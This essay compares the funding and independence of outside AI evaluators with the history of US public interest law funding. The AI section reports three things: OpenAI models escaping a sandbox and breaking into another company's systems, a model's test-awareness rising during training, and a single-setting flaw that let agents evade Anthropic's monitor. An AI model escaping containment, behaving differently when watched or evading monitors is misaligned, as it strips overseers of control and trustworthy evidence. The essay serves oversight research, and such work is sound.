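# Paying for independent AI evaluation: lessons from public interest law

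## Why outside AI evaluators depend on the companies they test

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews how it manages their risks. The companies discussed here are the few that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators ask, for example, whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank's computers, whether it deceives its users, and whether its developer would notice. Governments, customers and the public have a stake in the answers but mostly cannot investigate for themselves.

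AI companies also test their own models, which they can examine more closely than anyone else can. But a company judging its own product may go easy on it, so *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treated self-assessment as useful but unlikely to be enough.

Most outside AI evaluators need money, permission or at least goodwill from the companies they test. American public interest lawyers, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, have worked on a related problem for more than a century. They need others to fund their work without letting those funders control it. They have tried foundation grants, law school clinics, court-ordered fees, government money and business money, and their experience offers some evidence about what might work for AI evaluators.

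### The four steps of an evaluation

An evaluator obtains access, tests the model, reads internal evidence and publishes the results. The company can exert influence at every step.

Outside evaluators need a company's agreement to examine more than its public products and public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments go no further than these. But companies use some models only internally, and the safeguards on public versions can hide what the models could do without them. The paper describes one-off access contracts whose terms rarely become public, and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company can also turn an evaluator down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) warns that a company may be readier to invite a review when it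 expects a good result.

Even an invited evaluator may get only part of what it needs. In July and August 2026, the evaluators Redwood Research and METR (a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems) worked at OpenAI for six days. They were investigating how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved.

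An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. To measure hacking ability, for example, an evaluator might have the model attack a mock company network and record how far it gets. The model's developer decides which version the evaluator receives and how long the evaluator can use it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have demanded very short turnaround times.

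Until recently, companies often gave evaluators only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model they were about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks, which may arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants deeper access, but there is separate evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of remarks showing awareness of being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual in it. Signs of bad behaviour that were visible halfway through training can disappear by the end, and an evaluator who has only the final checkpoint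 cannot see that change.

Tests of a model also reveal little about the company that develops it. Evaluators therefore try to examine internal systems, interview staff and read documents, checking each source against the others. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from one product, Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabelled the traffic and let an agent avoid monitoring. A tester working from outside the company probably could not have found this flaw.

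Documents can be just as useful. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages of an Anthropic risk report that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material lets an evaluator disagree with a company on specifics. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

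The company decides which records to hand over and which employees to make available. If it has notice, it can tidy its documents, and staff may be more careful about what they say. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from an earlier survey.

Some companies have recently accepted embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. A month later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan for six of its people to spend four months inside OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access". This is a large improvement on testing a finished model from outside, but the company still decides what the evaluators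 can access.

At the last step, publication, the company often has the right to redact certain information from the evaluator's report. This can be reasonable, since details of training methods or security weaknesses could help competitors or attackers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check much of the argument themselves.

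Companies can also affect a report without editing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them had a right to approve the published text, but each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its own non-public information. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but outsiders know about this pressure only because METR disclosed it.

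### Five questions about independence

An evaluator can be free of a company's influence in one respect and subject to it in another, so simply labeling it independent or not is not very informative. It is more useful to ask who pays, who chooses the work, who controls access, who controls publication, and what happens when the payer leaves.

A hypothetical evaluator called Larch has eight staff, whose salaries come from a foundation's two-year grant. Larch decides for itself to study whether AI models could help an amateur attack a water utility. An AI company lends it an unreleased model for three weeks, free of charge, under a contract that allows the company to redact confidential details. The company has no control over Larch's payroll or choice of subject, but it controls Larch's access to the model and has some control over what Larch publishes. Without the foundation, Larch would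 have to find another funder or lay people off. It could keep its staff if the company withdrew, but it could then test only what any customer can buy. The free use of the model is therefore a form of in-kind support that Larch would struggle to replace.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing power and other resources. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep going over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examined, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources behind it never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the definition, and twelve projects is a small number, but the cases still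 show how a team can design tests without controlling how they are run. In a 2025 joint exercise among government AI institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran the models.

The standards proposed by evaluators and companies are strictest about money. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators they embed, doing other significant business with them, or making any payment depend on the findings. These conditions would allow a flat fee from the company. The letter also calls for full editorial control. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.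 Operational independence is difficult when the company supplies the model, the documents and the workspace.

### Why public interest law is a fair comparison

Public interest law is legal work for people or interests that could not otherwise afford representation, paid for mostly by someone other than the client. Examples include defending a tenant against eviction at a charity's expense and suing a government agency on behalf of people it has wrongly denied welfare.

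Public interest law resembles AI evaluation in two ways. First, both supply expertise against a better-funded party. The landlord has a lawyer and the tenant may not, while an AI company has far more staff, computing power and knowledge of its own model than any outsider. Second, the people who benefit cannot pay for the work. The tenant is too poor, and although AI evaluation benefits everyone whom a dangerous model might harm, no single person gains enough from a safety report to commission one, particularly when they can read the published version for free. Someone else has to fund the work, and may want a say in how it is done.

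Others have drawn lessons for technologists from public interest law. Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* is a memo about "public interest technology", a broad term for technical work that serves the public, such as in a government agency or charity. It draws on the research for an earlier report by Freedman Consulting (2016), which included interviews with 60 people. The Ford Foundation commissioned the work, according to its introduction, *Building a new field of Public Interest Technology*. Ford had been a major early funder of public interest law, so the memo partly describes its sponsor's own success.

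The memo lists six parallels between the two fields. Both had public momentum behind them, a market that supplied too few people to do the work, and worries about long-term funding. Both also faced needs spread over many subjects, lacked diversity in their professions, and attracted young people who wanted meaningful work. The points about the market and funding apply most directly to AI evaluators.

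As a measure of what is possible, the memo reports that there were about 92 public interest law centres at the time of the Ford-funded studies in the 1970s and more than 1,000 by 2000. But elsewhere it cites the same 1977 article for the claim that nearly 100 organisations existed before Ford's main investment. If both statements were true, the field would hardly have grown while Ford was building it. The growth by 2000 is large either way, but the memo does not establish how much of it Ford caused.

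The differences are more interesting for evaluators:

| | Lawyers, in the memo | Technologists, in the memo | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A required degree and a shared idea of what a lawyer is | No standard test or association | No institutions to accredit or certify them, according to Kalkar and colleagues |
| Training | Law schools can expose students to public interest work | Many routes, formal and informal | A small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with AI company staff |
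| Business model | Independent organisations are central to the field | Very few independent organisations | Some specialist organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research |

Freedman Consulting doubted whether the independent organisation, a business model so important in law, would suit technologists at all. Independent organisations that evaluate AI now exist, but they have not yet shown that they can last.

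The memo also notes that lawyers move fairly easily between private firms and public interest work, and describes the lack of similar routes for technologists as a problem. But an evaluator who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to soften this year's findings, so Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods. The memo's advice to seek help from large technology companies creates a similar conflict of interest, because evaluators test some of those companies. Its advice to draw on several kinds of funder is safer.

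### A right to sue and permission to test

The memo omits the most important difference, which is that a lawyer can use the courts to make a defendant cooperate. If a client has a valid claim, the lawyer can file a lawsuit, and the defendant has to respond. Before trial, in a stage American lawyers call discovery, the lawyer can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. If the defendant refuses, a judge can order it to comply and penalise it if it still does not. The defendant cannot choose the opposing lawyer or end the case by withdrawing its consent.

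An outside evaluator usually has no legal procedure for compelling a company to share evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that outside evaluators need access to the models and "permission from developers". Researchers can test public products without a contract, but they may lose their accounts or face legal threats unless a safe harbour (a promise or law that protects good-faith research) covers them. They must ask the company for internal evidence. Any of the four companies in METR's risk assessment could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason, and METR could not have appealed to a judge.

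When an AI company stops cooperating with an evaluator, the evaluator loses its access, and no donor can buy that access back. If a foundation stops funding a public interest law firm, the firm's clients still have the right to go to court, and another funder can take over the case.

The lawyer's power has limits too. A lawyer needs a client with a claim that the law recognises, which often means waiting until somebody has been harmed, whereas evaluators hope to find the danger beforehand. Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claim, and a judge can keep the results confidential. Litigation can also make an evaluator's work harder. Charnock and colleagues point out that once a company has shared board minutes and incident reports with an outsider, courts may be able to compel their disclosure, which gives the company a reason not to share them.

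Inspection does not inherently require the inspected party's consent. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present, and that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Legislators have only begun to move toward mandatory inspection for AI. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, though the developers will still hire the auditors.

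## Foundation grants and the first public interest law firms

Foundations have paid for many of the American lawyers who represent people who cannot afford one. In one of the earliest examples, from the 1920s, a foundation funded a civil rights organisation, and historians still disagree about whether it helped the organisation carry out its own plans or replaced those plans with others.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

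In 1920 a Harvard undergraduate named Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union that year, persuaded him to accept the money and give it away. The resulting foundation, formally the American Fund for Public Service but usually called the Garland Fund, opened in 1922 and grew to nearly $2 million during the stock market boom (Witt, 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). It was tiny compared with the Rockefeller foundations, which had already given away $575 million. About a dozen directors ran the Garland Fund, including liberals, socialists, labour organisers and a few communists.

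One of the Fund's directors, James Weldon Johnson, also ran the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then the leading civil rights organisation. The NAACP's main campaign was against lynching, the murder of Black Americans by white mobs. In 1922 and 1923 the Fund gave the NAACP about $3,400 to publicise an anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. The NAACP then won a Supreme Court case for twelve Black men in Arkansas whose trial a mob had dominated, and its leaders became more interested in litigation.

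In 1930 the Fund's directors promised the NAACP $100,000 for a campaign of lawsuits against segregation. The campaign came to focus on schools and eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling that states may not segregate public schools by race.

Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the NAACP did not freely choose this direction. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of organisations that badly need it. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP and no donor had given it as much as $1,000, because wealthy people considered it too radical. Francis also counted how often the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 mentioned racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, when education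 rose sharply.

The Fund changed its rules shortly before the grant. Garland had told the directors not to control the groups they supported, and at first they only responded to applications. In May 1929 they stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects sponsored by a director or a board committee. A committee of Johnson and two white directors, Morris Ernst and Lewis Gannett, took charge of civil rights. In 1924 Johnson had advised the Fund to put the campaign against lynching first and listed fairer school funding last. The committee's October 1929 plan, which would have cost about $300,000, called for equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. Its smallest budget item was $10,000 for work on lynching.

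Francis's most direct evidence is a set of letters from March 1930, when Ernst was pressing Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper version of its plan. White complained to Johnson that the NAACP had already explained its plans and their costs. Johnson suspected that Ernst wanted something he had not yet stated. White finally sent Ernst a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and said he had "no pride of authorship". The plan that the Fund's directors approved, by six votes to five, did not include a programme against lynching. A joint committee with three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP would oversee the money.

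The approved plan still covered four subjects: education, segregated railway cars, jury discrimination and residential segregation. Then the Depression destroyed much of the Fund's wealth. In 1933 its committee asked for $20,000 to work on education and transport, and the board approved $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, who became the NAACP's full-time lawyer in 1934, thought this was too little for two national campaigns and kept only education. At least part of the narrowing came from a shortage of money rather than anyone's preference.

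### Who changed whom

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, originally answered that the NAACP had captured the Fund. The best evidence is in his draft book chapter (Witt 2020), which shows that the directors at first did not want to fund Black schools. They refused grants for children's education as a matter of policy. They thought richer foundations already paid for Black schools, and they disliked the deferential kind of schooling those foundations supported. In January 1925 Baldwin told the Black intellectual W. E. B. Du Bois that "Negro education" was "a little out of our field". That August the directors resolved to concentrate on the labour movement. On Witt's account, Johnson and Du Bois then worked out how to interest the directors, by presenting better Black schools in the South as a way to organise American workers.

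This weakens Francis's claim that education became the NAACP's cause because the Fund's white directors believed it should be. It weakens her broader point less, because Witt also reports that Johnson looked for a new kind of proposal after the directors blocked an NAACP application. The NAACP may have thought of the schools campaign itself but chosen it because the Fund might pay for it.

In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, a guide to his book on the Fund, Witt (2025) says he no longer finds it very interesting to ask who captured whom. He prefers the phrase "mutual remaking" to describe how the Fund brought labour unions and Black organisations into contact, and sometimes into conflict, and how both changed as a result. He also explains why the 1930 vote on the NAACP grant was close. Communist directors and their allies, including Baldwin, opposed the grant because they wanted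 to support groups that campaigned for Black self-determination in the South. The realistic alternative to the lawsuits may therefore have been no grant at all, rather than a grant for work against lynching.

Several scholars' views remain closer to Francis's. Witt's 2022 lecture lists Risa Goluboff and Mark Tushnet, who treat the Fund as a cautionary example, and others who make arguments like Francis's. Dudziak (2025) praised Witt's book but hoped that wealthy people today would give their money away without a master plan rather than use the Fund as a template.

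Francis's count of board minutes cannot settle the dispute, since any board will spend more time on a campaign once there is money for it. The letters are stronger evidence. They show that a director of the Fund shaped a proposal the NAACP was supposed to have written, and that an NAACP leader felt unable to refuse. But the resulting plan covered four kinds of segregation, and schools became the sole subject only later. Francis adds that the NAACP never entirely gave up its campaign against lynching and kept lobbying Congress about it.

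The Fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000. The NAACP, and the separate legal organisation that grew out of it, continued the campaign for a quarter of a century with their own resources. The Fund's influence on the choice of work, whatever its extent, lasted much longer than its money. A donor could similarly influence what an AI evaluator works on. If the only large grants available were for tests of hacking ability, an evaluator whose staff worried more about deception might spend years on hacking, even if the donor never tried to change its findings.

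### How Ford built a field

The Ford Foundation had far more money than the Garland Fund and used it to create whole organisations. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who became Ford's president in 1966, considered racial equality the country's most urgent domestic concern. *Many Roads to Justice* (McClymont and Golub, 2000), a history Ford published of its own legal grants, reports that minority rights groups received 2.5% of the foundation's annual giving in 1960 and 36.5% in 1968.

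Some of this money went to established organisations. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that Ford gave the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund $1 million in 1966 for a national office for the rights of the poor. In 1969 Ford added a $1.15 million general support grant, which the recipient may spend as it judges best. Between 1968 and 1972 Ford also gave start-up money to seven new civil rights groups, including the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Native American Rights Fund and the Women's Law Fund.

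From 1970, Ford was the main funder of a newer kind of organisation, the public interest law firm. Their founders thought that poor people were not the only ones who lacked a lawyer. For example, when a government agency decided whether to take a useless drug off the market, lawyers took part for the manufacturer but not for the people who might buy the drug. Charles Halpern co-founded one of these firms, the Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) in Washington. In *Public Interest Law*, an article from the mid-1970s, he writes that CLASP's four lawyers spent their first six months rent-free in a colleague's house, with the photocopier on the kitchen table. Smaller foundations gave the first grants, and Ford's first major grant arrived about a year after CLASP opened.

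The main firms that relied on Ford and a few other foundations had different specialities:

| Firm | Main work |
|---|---|
| Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) | Federal agencies, with law students as trainees |
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) | Environment, including air pollution standards |
| Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) | Environment, including the pesticide DDT |
| Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund | Environment, for an existing membership organisation |
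| Citizens Communication Center | Regulation of broadcasting |
| Public Advocates | California, including people displaced by urban renewal |
| Center for Law in the Public Interest | California state matters |
| Institute for Public Interest Representation | Cases combined with legal education |

Halpern wrote that an organisation calling itself a "Center" or a "Fund" might consist of two or three inexperienced lawyers. Even so, *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin, 2015) credits the environmental firms with delaying the trans-Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years, blocking a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helping to remove DDT from the American market.

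### Ford's safeguards

Lawsuits against government agencies were likely to make enemies, so Ford set up an advisory committee of four eminent lawyers: William Gossett, Orison Marden, Bernard Segal and Whitney North Seymour Sr. Bundy regularly attended its meetings. Sabin found that the committee assessed each firm's board and the internal committee that oversaw the firm's litigation. Gordon Harrison, one of the Ford officials in charge of the grants, said these advisers helped to "tranquilize the doubters". Their reputations protected the programme from nervous trustees, regulators and other critics.

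Ford's stated policy for the civil rights groups was to support organisations and leave decisions about particular lawsuits to them. But Ford had considerable influence over who made those decisions, especially at the start. It made NRDC's founders merge two groups. It held back CLASP's grant for more than a year, until CLASP had proved itself with money from small foundations and added establishment lawyers to its board. It also pressed Bruce Terris, one of CLASP's founders, to give up either his post in the local Democratic Party or his place at the firm. Terris left for private practice before the first grant arrived.

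Another lawyer, Victor Yannacone, complained that EDF had forced him out to please Ford. He had other disagreements with his colleagues, so Ford may not have been the main reason. But notes from a meeting at Ford in December 1969 describe him as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled". A funder with such strong views about a firm's lawyers can influence its cases without choosing them.

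Some lawyers were wary of depending on foundations. Marian Wright Edelman, whose Washington Research Project later became the Children's Defense Fund, said that foundations wanted respectable boards as "a front". She preferred to collect smaller grants from many foundations so that none of them could cripple her organisation by leaving. When Public Citizen, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's group, opened a litigation office in 1972, it decided not to rely on foundations at all and paid for the work with publication sales and individual donations.

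Ford's conditions had a practical purpose, because a firm with a respected board was easier to defend against political attack. Such an attack came within months of Ford's first grants.

### The 1970 dispute over tax exemption

The firms could accept foundation grants only because they were charities for tax purposes. That status also let individual donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, decided which organisations qualified.

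Congress was already suspicious of Ford. In 1967 the foundation had given $475,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, which used part of the money to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. Ford had also paid for travel by members of Congress and made grants to former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy. Members of Congress questioned Bundy about such grants in February 1969. Two months later Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, began asking Bundy about reports that Ford planned to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law.

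Ford's legal advisers were unsure whether the new firms would qualify for tax exemption. Lewis Powell, who later joined the Supreme Court, advised that they would not. Ford's staff then found a retired justice who thought they would.

In the autumn of 1970 the IRS denied NRDC a tax exemption for its legal work and effectively suspended the exemptions of public interest law groups in general. IRS staff accepted that legal work for poor people or for civil rights was charitable, but they doubted that lawsuits for a broad cause such as the environment were. They also worried that the firms might serve their donors' private interests or disrupt the courts. The decision held up Ford's money for NRDC.

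The firms and their supporters campaigned against the ruling. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, sent President Nixon a telegram asking him to have it reversed. The heads of Nixon's new environmental agencies and his consumer adviser publicly supported the firms. Tax law professors told the Treasury that the firms were showing restless students they could seek change through the courts instead of disorder. After about six weeks the IRS withdrew its ruling, accepted that public interest law was a charitable activity and granted NRDC its exemption. Sabin found no clear evidence that the White House had prompted the IRS's action against the firms, although it had pressed the agency to act against left-wing groups that received foundation money.

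The settlement let exempt firms accept fees only under rules that the IRS had yet to write, and several years later Halpern was still waiting for them. Courts had by then begun to order defendants to pay the fees of some public interest lawyers, so the delay cost the firms income. It also stopped them from subsidising their public interest cases with ordinary paid work.

Exempt firms also had to accept what Halpern described as an IRS ban on lobbying, and the Alaska pipeline case shows how much that could matter. In 1970 environmental groups obtained a court order that stopped the government from issuing permits for the pipeline. The Interior Department spent almost two years studying the environmental effects and then approved the plan. An appeals court still found the permit illegal, because a federal statute limited how wide a strip of public land a pipeline could occupy. The oil companies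 asked Congress to change the law and lobbied heavily, which the lawyers who had won in court were not allowed to do. The Senate tied, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in favour of construction.

For most firms this was probably still a good bargain. The Center on Corporate Responsibility, which pressed companies on their treatment of minorities, consumers and the environment, applied for an exemption, but the IRS failed to act on the application. By the time a federal court ordered the agency to grant the exemption, the Center had almost ceased to function without one. Foundation money had made the firms independent of the companies and agencies they sued, but it left them dependent on tax officials, who could stop the money without going to court.

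### Measuring the new field

In 1972 Ford gave $500,000 for a study of public interest law by the economist Burton Weisbrod, the law professor Joel Handler and their colleagues. In *Public Interest Law*, Louise Trubek (2011) calls this an astounding sum for the time and reports that Ford wanted a theoretical justification for its grants. The resulting book, published in 1978, offered an economic justification. Markets provide too little legal help for interests that many people share, because no single person gains enough to pay for it, and government does not fill the whole gap. Nonprofit firms could therefore do work that neither private lawyers nor public agencies would do. According to case studies in the book, agencies made better decisions when such firms took part.

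Ford paid for research on the value of its own programme, a conflict of interest much like that of an AI company that pays its evaluator. The researchers were free to follow the evidence and had outside academic advisers. But they studied public interest law as an institution and did not try to judge individual firms, so Ford could learn from the book why such firms might be worth having, but not which of its grants had succeeded.

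The Council for Public Interest Law, which grew out of a Ford-sponsored conference in San Diego and acted as a trade association, counted the firms in a 1975 survey. According to a summary by the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor association that is critical of Ford's activism, the Council found 86 groups with 589 salaried lawyers, or just under seven per group. About 70% of the groups had started between 1969 and 1974. Over those five years, the groups reported $61 million from donors, more than half of it from Ford.

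The figures leave little doubt that the field depended on one foundation, but they are less informative about the field's size. Around the same time, Halpern wrote that the public interest bar had never had more than a few dozen lawyers. He evidently meant a much narrower group, perhaps only the new firms working on issues such as consumer protection and the environment. Louise Trubek notes that the Council had its own reasons for drawing boundaries around the field. A distinct "brand" helped the tax-exempt firms raise money, but a larger industry made the sums they requested look more reasonable.

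An average of seven lawyers is also a poor guide to the size of a typical group, because a few large organisations can raise it. The timing of the growth does not prove that Ford caused all of it. In the same years Congress passed a series of environmental laws, and courts became more willing to hear suits from citizens' groups. Ford's money probably let lawyers use these opportunities sooner and in greater numbers. The survey cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the legal changes. Because it counted groups operating in 1975, it also could not show how many would survive once Ford spent less.

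### After the first grants

Many of the firms had begun as experiments that nobody expected to be permanent. By the mid-1970s Halpern could see that foundations would soon reconsider their support, and several lawyers had already left for more secure jobs in conventional practice. Few clients could replace the foundations' funding. The later stages of the pipeline case alone took more than 4,000 hours of lawyers' time, which even a fairly prosperous environmental group could not afford.

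The Council responded with *Balancing the Scales of Justice*, a 1976 report on how to finance the field. Ford, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation paid for it. The Council expected foundations to remain important but hoped for more from large law firms and the organised bar. It also counted on government to fund some groups directly and to pass laws that would help private parties enforce public rights in court. Halpern had described a related idea, a national fund run by leaders of the profession that would replace separate grants lasting a year or two. He warned against letting it become the only source of money, since a single funder, however well-meaning, would reduce the variety of interests that the firms represented.

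Ford changed direction gradually. The recession of the 1970s forced it to cut its budget, and Franklin Thomas became its president in 1979. Lynn Walker Huntley, a former Ford official, recalled that under Thomas public interest law became a means of helping vulnerable groups "rather than an end in and of itself". Ford kept funding the core work of the national civil rights groups it had helped establish. A firm that represented consumers or the general public would have had a weaker claim to funding under this policy, even if it had done everything Ford originally asked.

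A firm's fallback options depended on its earlier choices. EDF had built a membership and filed suits in its own name, so it had supporters to appeal to and a direct stake in its cases. Public Citizen had never needed Ford's money. The Center on Corporate Responsibility had no tax exemption and, it seems, too little other support to wait for one. It collapsed while its application was pending at the IRS.

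Public interest law groups could also last without a membership. The Philanthropy Roundtable names both NRDC and CLASP, which started with foundation grants and law school partnerships, among the groups that grew more influential after the 1970s. In the 1980s, the civil rights groups faced a less friendly Justice Department and had to ration their efforts. Ford continued to fund their running costs, which let them change strategy as conditions worsened. Grants for particular projects would have made this harder.

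Firms that rely on donations from members also have a reason to choose cases their donors like, and donors may prefer dramatic cases to dull ones. But thousands of small donors seldom leave at once, while a single foundation can change its priorities at one board meeting.

### Two early criticisms

The law professor Richard Stewart argued in 1975 that public interest lawyers were self-appointed and unaccountable representatives of the public. According to Louise Trubek's summary, he also thought that including them in an agency's deliberations would produce compromises that did not secure the public good.

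Ford's record supports part of this. Its safeguards made the lawyers answer mostly to other eminent lawyers. Consumers had no vote on CLASP's board, and people living beside a planned motorway had no say in whether NRDC chose to work on that motorway or on a dam. Even the Garland Fund had the head of the NAACP on its board, although one Black director among a dozen could not guarantee that the Fund would follow the NAACP's priorities.

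The criticism that the lawyers appointed themselves is weaker when it comes to results, because they could only raise questions for public officials to decide. In 1969 they petitioned the Department of Agriculture to begin proceedings against DDT. The department had no procedure for petitions from citizens, so the petition sat on a secretary's desk. An appeals court ruled that the petitioners were entitled to a review and that their evidence was strong enough to require formal proceedings. Both sides could present evidence at the seven-month hearing that followed. The newly created Environmental Protection Agency then cancelled DDT's registrations, and the appeals court upheld the decision in December 1973.

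AI evaluators are open to the same complaint and have a weaker defence against it. They also choose which dangers to study, but usually no opponent can challenge their evidence at a hearing and no judge decides who is right. They therefore have to rely more on publishing their methods and letting others check them.

David Trubek, another law professor, reviewed *Balancing the Scales of Justice* in 1977. He largely supported the firms but thought their financial plan was utopian because it relied too heavily on foundations and the bar. He also noted that clients who do not pay have little control over their lawyers, who may then pursue their own political aims.

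The bar rarely funded public interest firms. Local lawyers supported firms in Beverly Hills, Boston and Philadelphia through their bar membership dues, but these were exceptions, and Halpern called the profession's history of voluntary giving discouraging. Large firms had started programmes of free legal work when they were struggling to recruit idealistic graduates, and many of those programmes faded once jobs became scarce. Court-awarded fees were also uncertain. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to let the lawyers who had challenged the Alaska pipeline recover theirs.

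The record on foundations is more mixed. Ford's change of priorities justified the warning about relying on it, but Ford supported the civil rights groups for decades, and the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation also gave sustained support. By 2011 Louise Trubek could describe public interest law as a permanent part of the American legal system, so the field evidently found funding, even if not in the proportions the Council had planned. The most disappointing part of the plan was its reliance on voluntary donations from prosperous lawyers, whose clients were often sued by the organisations they were asked to fund.

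## Law school clinics

Public interest law firms had to look for new money whenever a foundation changed its priorities. Law schools offered a partial solution because they could put lawyers on a university payroll. A law school clinic is a small law office inside a university, where students earn academic credit by representing real clients under a licensed lawyer's supervision. The school typically pays the supervisor and doesn't charge the clients.

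The students do much of what a junior lawyer does. They interview clients, collect facts, draft documents and prepare for trial, and many courts let them argue the case too. Clients who couldn't afford a lawyer get one for free, and the students learn things that are hard to teach in a lecture. The Ford Foundation describes clinics as a "pipeline" for new public interest lawyers, although many of the trainees go into other work. Adam Babich, who directed the environmental clinic at Tulane University in New Orleans, wrote in *How the Tulane Environmental Law Clinic Survived the Shintech Controversy* (2002) that he was pleased its graduates were working on both sides of environmental disputes.

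Because students are not licensed lawyers, they can appear in court only if the court's rules allow it. Before 1957 only one state had a student practice programme. By 1973, 42 of the 51 American jurisdictions had rules permitting student practice, according to the *Clinical Legal Education in the United States of America Time Line*. A court that grants this permission can also narrow it, as later happened to Tulane's clinic.

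### How Ford's money spread the clinics

Duke University opened the first clinic inside a law school in 1931, and by the 1950s about 25 schools had some kind of legal aid programme. Students often volunteered in these programmes without earning credit. Many professors looked down on practical training, because law schools had spent decades persuading universities that they were more than trade schools.

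William Pincus, a Ford Foundation official, wanted every law student to work with poor clients. From 1959 to 1968, Ford funded two small grant-making bodies that together gave law schools about $790,000. In 1968 Pincus left Ford to run a larger successor, the Council on Legal Education for Professional Responsibility (CLEPR). The law professor Lester Brickman joined its small staff the following year and describes its methods in the *Transcription of Oral History Interview with Lester Brickman* (2008). He recalls that Ford gave CLEPR $10 million over ten years.

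Pincus knew that a school might close its clinic as soon as the grant ended, so he made each school take over the cost gradually. Suppose a clinic cost $90,000 a year. In the first year of a three-year grant, CLEPR might pay $60,000 and the school $30,000, some of it as office space. By the third year the shares would have reversed, so when the grant ended, the school would need to find only another $30,000 a year. Brickman was unsure of the exact proportions, but he considered this arrangement the key to CLEPR's success.

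CLEPR also required schools to give academic credit, and it mainly funded clinics that the schools ran themselves. Pincus offered extra money to elite schools, which he expected others to imitate. Harvard used its grant to hire Gary Bellow, a leading legal aid lawyer, and later gave him tenure. Most clinic teachers elsewhere got separate career tracks or long-term contracts instead. The university paid their salaries, but they had less protection than other professors if their cases angered powerful people.

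The funder's preferences also affected the clinics' work. *Prefatory Remark* (Ferren, 1980), a judge's tribute to Pincus, reports that Pincus insisted on students helping individual clients face to face. Some schools wanted grants for advising citizens' groups or working in public agencies, but Pincus refused to count these as clinics. He was not perfectly consistent, since CLEPR also made 11 grants for student prosecutors in 1970. Still, a school that wanted CLEPR's money had good reason to take a tenant's eviction case rather than a neighbourhood's dispute with a factory.

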